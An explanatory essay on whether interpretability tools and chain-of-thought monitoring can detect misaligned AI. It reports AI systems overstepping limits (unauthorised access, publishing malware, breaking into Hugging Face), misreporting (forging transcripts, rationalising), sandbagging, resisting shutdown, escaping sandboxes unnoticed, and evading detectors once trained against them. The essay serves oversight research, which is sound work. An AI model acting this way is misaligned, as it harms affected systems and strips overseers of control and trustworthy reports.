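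Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider it impractical to use a verbalizer on all of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Auditors most need help with long tasks, but they have to choose which parts of those tasks to read with it.

The Jacobian lens takes less compute than a verbalizer and reads out single words. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, whether or not the model goes on to output them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the concepts the lens finds to thoughts that people can consciously access and describe. Because the lens applies one fixed calculation at each layer, it is much less able than a verbalizer to produce a made-up explanation, though it can still return spurious words. It may also miss anything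 the model doesn't represent in a form close to words. According to the design company ZURB, Tom McGrath of Goodfire warns that something can be present without showing up, and that auditing calls for more of a guarantee.

### What white-box evidence added after real incidents

These tools had a harder test than a planned audit in 2026, when several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but misconfigured environments left them connected to the internet. In the most serious of the four incidents Anthropic assessed, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository while repeatedly writing that everything around it was simulated.

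In its first report, in July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation. In a later assessment, it concluded that the model had been biased towards seeing a simulation, and that the company should not have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on what the model said.

Most of the evidence for the new view came from black-box experiments. Investigators took the outputs Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. The investigators also replayed the moment when it was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often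 as before.

The white-box results were weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model referred to the environment as simulated, a verbalizer description suggested that it was real, although the nearby text expressed no such doubt. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. It detected words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable sentences. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

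Signs of rationalisation were rarer still, appearing consistently in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its surroundings simulated. The verbalizer described some of these answers as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may just be an accurate summary of the text, since the model was arguing that it could continue. For an internal research model involved in another incident, the team found the signal in 10 of 210 answers where the model continued, and no reliable signal in answers where it stopped. That comparison is more informative, but it rests on very few cases.

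Anthropic's investigators say they trust written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But when the investigators tested new monitors that read the chain of thought, Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitors to classify the environment as simulated, so they would have missed the incident. This is a good reason to have a second source of evidence, such as the model's internals. However, the internal signal is far from dependable enough to detect such incidents, since it appeared in 19% of the relevant actions and was found by people who already knew what had gone wrong.

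Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a separate case, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI (2026) published its own investigation on the same day.

### The new priorities

Investigations like these are one reason Lindsey gives for the change of direction he announced on 3 December 2026. The interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components work together. It now puts more weight on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think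 and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction.

Lindsey argues that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led to its decision. He wants interpretability to help explain such episodes to the public, catch misbehaviour as it happens, and anticipate how future training will shape a model.

His other main reason is that outputs and written reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey cites a similar concern at OpenAI. He concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying white-box monitoring has become more urgent. Judging by the verbalizer results, improving and evaluating it will still take a lot of work.

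## Why some researchers rely more on other safety methods

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that looking inside a powerful AI system might be the only realistic way to make sure it wasn't deceiving people. By May 2025 he had changed his mind. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) says he does not expect any current line of research to produce highly reliable checks on a superintelligent system. He still wants developers to use interpretability, but as one layer of defence among several.

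Nanda now calls the main argument for his former view an "isolated demand for rigor". The argument is that a deceptive system can tell its developers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal computation seems much harder. His objection is that this holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either, because superposition and the errors in current tools leave too much unexplained, even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. By high reliability he means about a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems did interpretability research themselves.

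To check the first systems powerful enough to transform society, he would probably start by having another language model read their chain of thought. He also suggests editing a model's reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested, asking many copies the same questions and looking for inconsistencies, and setting traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. Interpretability would add a check that fails for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same models, the second check adds nothing.

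Nanda's team has also changed its approach. In December 2025, the team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models working through many steps in complex environments (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for working on tasks with measurable results that stand in for a concrete safety goal, instead of trying to understand a model completely.

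In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda said he starts with "the simplest, dumbest technique" and tries something fancier only if it fails. His example was an experiment in which models resisted being shut down before they had finished a set of maths problems. A colleague, Sen Rajamanoharan, read the models' reasoning and found that they seemed to be trying to finish the task, not to preserve themselves. When he told them that being shut down mattered more than the problems, they stopped resisting, and the project ended without anyone using interpretability tools.

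Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, goes further. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Hiscott argue that researchers should stop expecting to explain a model from its smallest parts upwards, just as meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule. A model's weights can fill terabytes, and a summary short enough for a person to hold in mind would probably leave out the rare cases where safety problems tend to arise. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's poor track record. For example, researchers on a 2023 DeepMind study spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

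Some researchers would rather work on representation engineering, which involves finding patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing them. According to the AI Frontiers article, this approach has already made models more honest and harder to attack. It is still a white-box method, so these researchers object to only one way of looking inside models.

Both essays respond to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rather than to Lindsey. Amodei argued in 2025 that looking inside models might let developers systematically block jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Lindsey's claim that interpretability adds "another dimension" to other tests is close to Nanda's view, and representation engineering studies directions like the one his team suppressed in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lindsey and Nanda also both helped write the list of unsolved problems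 that Sharkey and colleagues published in 2025. The priorities update moved Lindsey's team closer to DeepMind's approach a year later, although it kept a larger role for basic research.

### Can a white-box tool show that a model is not deceptive?

To show that a model has no deceptive mechanism, auditors would need to know that their search hadn't missed one. In the discussion under *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader asked whether auditors would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

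Another reader proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a system from only that part. This would remove any deception hidden in the remaining 0.1%, and the system might still be useful enough to help with safety research. The approach resembles running a replacement model without its error nodes.

One reply was that existing explanations account for more like 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they describe. A second objection is that, even with better coverage, a label can be wrong, and the exact strength of an SAE feature's activation can carry information that the label leaves out. A system built only from "understood" features could therefore still contain something that nobody has understood. Many individually sensible rules can also combine to produce surprising behaviour.

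AISI ran into this problem in a 2025 auditing game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably work out which ones. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations did somewhat better, but when the auditors applied them naively, they gave misleading results because of other behaviours the first team had trained into the models.

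More training worked best at recovering the hidden ability. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models to full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to remove sandbagging can use this method without knowing which models do it, but the method is much less useful to an auditor who needs to know whether a model intended to deceive.

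Auditors have more success with hidden goals. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, wrote in a personal comment in May 2026 that auditors can usually find a goal planted in a model if the model is aware of it. They can use white-box techniques, or write the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue. Taylor also warned that today's tests may be "easy-mode" compared with those that more capable models will require.

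The evidence on this question supports the sceptics, and the 2025 joint paper that Lindsey led had already conceded much of their point by treating a search that finds nothing as weak evidence of safety. Nanda and Lindsey could still disagree about how strongly a positive finding counts as evidence. A commenter who works on AI control, the design of safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to defeat them, doubted that evidence from activations alone would convince others that a model was deceptive. The unexpected Russian replies were an easier case because anyone could inspect the faulty training examples.

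### Do elaborate tools beat simple ones?

The classifiers in the sandbagging game were linear probes, which 80,000 Hours quotes Nanda as calling "a really simple, really boring technique" that actually works. To build one, researchers collect examples of the thing they want to detect, such as harmful requests, along with examples that lack it. They record the model's activations *h* on each and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

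*w* · *h* + *b*

is high for the first set and low for the second. A developer can then calculate the score while the model runs, with one multiplication per number in *h*. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, having a second language model read everything might cost a hundred times as much.

In 2025 Nanda's team compared how well probes and SAEs detect harmful intent in requests. The SAEs did worse than the probes, which reached 99.9% accuracy even on jailbreaks that had bypassed the model's normal refusals. The result contributed to DeepMind's decision that March to put less effort into SAEs. SAEs had also needed a lot of resources, as the set for Google's Gemma 2 models took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computation as training GPT-3.

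Probes do better in the comparison partly because they are trained only to separate labelled examples of harm from other examples. An SAE is trained without labels, so it may split harm across many features or lose part of it in the reconstruction error. Training an SAE to use few features can also produce odd ones. Nanda's example is a feature for words that start with E, except "elephant", because the SAE already has an elephant feature and can use fewer features by not activating both.

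Nanda's December 2025 talk drew a similar lesson from the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where simple steering of the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. One simple way to find a steering direction is to average the activations on prompts that look like tests, average them again on prompts that look like ordinary use, and subtract:

*v* = mean(*h* on test-like prompts) − mean(*h* on ordinary prompts)

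This takes a few dozen prompts and no SAE.

But a researcher can only write those prompts after deciding to look for evaluation awareness. A probe for harmful requests would not have shown Lindsey's team that features related to fake content had grown during training. This also fits DeepMind's results, since Nanda's case against SAEs is strongest when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

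The elaborate tools' ability to find unknown problems is much less certain. The summary of Nanda's interview counts the hidden-objective game as a success for SAEs, but later tests gave SAEs little support, and verbalizers still failed in most runs. Probes are also limited because developers have few confirmed examples of a frontier model deceiving them on purpose. A probe trained on made-to-order examples may learn to recognise a style of writing or a role-play instead of deception. The evidence fairly clearly favours probes for routine monitoring of a known danger, but nobody has yet shown that any tool works well for open-ended searches.

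### Will the chain of thought stay informative?

Nanda's preferred method, reading the chain of thought, depends on models continuing to write down what matters. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this kind of monitoring a promising but fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. The evidence was still encouraging in March 2026, when OpenAI researchers reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models were poor at shaping their written reasoning on request.

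By the end of the year, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six minutes.

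AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, although they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests show what models can do when asked, not how often they do it unprompted.

A third experiment tested a monitor with access only to a model's actions while the model tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, but it still refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

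The sandbox result is also a problem for AI control. The control researcher who commented on Nanda's post had argued against relying on written reasoning, because future models might reason in ways nobody can read, so that researcher's own work assumes that the chain of thought is unavailable. The AISI experiment suggests that monitors restricted to actions are becoming less effective too, at least when the sandbox is weak. AISI still treats monitoring as a core safeguard in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and considers it useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning.

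OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigates where the trend comes from by measuring how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict ordinary text better before any further training can also do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over what a model writes. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draws the same conclusion from a wider collection of evidence.

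There is also some evidence that developers can push back. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. In terms of information theory, it raises

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

which is the uncertainty about the output *Y* that disappears once someone has read the reasoning *C*. They tried this on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative, and monitoring improved in every case. It also helped on models with no such damage. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so it doesn't directly teach a model to please one. Whether it would work on a model that does most of a task without writing is a harder question.

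A break-in in July 2026 shows that written reasoning can still be useful for safety. AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry quotes OpenAI's statement that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the break-in using about 1,300 transcripts, and METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "interpretability". However, METR found that the agents had made small changes to roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

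Nanda's advice to start with the chain of thought was sensible in 2025, and it probably would have worked in the OpenAI case. The later results support Lindsey's claim that developers will soon need something else, but they don't show that white-box monitoring is ready to replace chain-of-thought monitoring. Existing activation monitors don't improve when the chain of thought becomes less informative, even though a good one would then be more valuable.

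### Do white-box signals survive training that rewards hiding?

Developers might be tempted to use a successful detector in training, penalising a model whenever its activations suggest deception. This could make the model more honest, but it could also teach the model to deceive in ways the detector misses.

Suppose a model's activations are a list of two numbers, and a probe reads only the first and raises an alarm when it exceeds 1. When the model is about to deceive someone, its activations are (2, 0). Training could make the model stop deceiving, or it could shift the same information to the second number, giving (0, 2). Later layers can adapt to read it there, so the deception continues without triggering the alarm. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so any one probe ignores many directions.

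In experiments that trained models against detectors, some models became honest, particularly when the training also kept them from drifting far from their starting point. Others kept misbehaving with activations that no longer triggered the detector, and some learned to write justifications that kept it from flagging their misconduct. A detector can also stop working even when the model isn't penalized for triggering it, because ordinary training gradually changes how a model represents things.

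Written reasoning is open to the same pressure. One of the models that Bakker and Anwar repaired had learned to hide its intentions after training against a monitor that read its chain of thought. A commenter on Nanda's post argued that activations may be more reliable than text in practice, because companies put a lot of work into making their models' text sound friendly and very little into making the activations look good. That is plausible today, but the advantage would shrink if companies began to train on the results of their white-box tools.

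They could do this unintentionally. If a team retrains a model whenever a detector raises an alarm and releases the first version that doesn't trigger it, the team is selecting for activations the detector doesn't flag, whether or not the underlying problem is fixed. Keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for the final check would help, provided nobody retrains the model each time one of them raises an alarm.

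### How much Anthropic's own risk assessment depends on interpretability

The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight main claims, none of them specifically about interpretability. The most relevant claim is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour broadly and that Anthropic hasn't discovered.

Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the details of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. White-box audits like those of Lindsey's team are part of the alignment assessment, which also includes a large amount of behavioural testing. The assessment takes up about six pages of a report that runs to 186, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

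Anthropic considers each of the four grounds strong enough alone to support only "unlikely" for such misalignment, and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. Nanda recommends combining imperfect defences in much the same way, but this works only to the extent that the grounds don't share a weakness. One shared weakness could be evaluation awareness, which Anthropic lists among the limitations. It could make both the current assessment and the company's experience with earlier models, which faced similar tests, look too favourable. White-box evidence could be more valuable than its small share of the report suggests, because suppressing evaluation awareness is one of the few ways to check for this weakness.

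In other parts of the case, Anthropic assumes that some misalignment may go undetected and considers whether it could prevent the worst harm. The safeguards there include automated monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes. Overall, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

METR reviewed this section of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions. They checked Anthropic's written argument but did not independently test the white-box evidence, because they had no access to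 the models or to the experiments behind the alignment assessment. They expect different terms for METR's future reviews.
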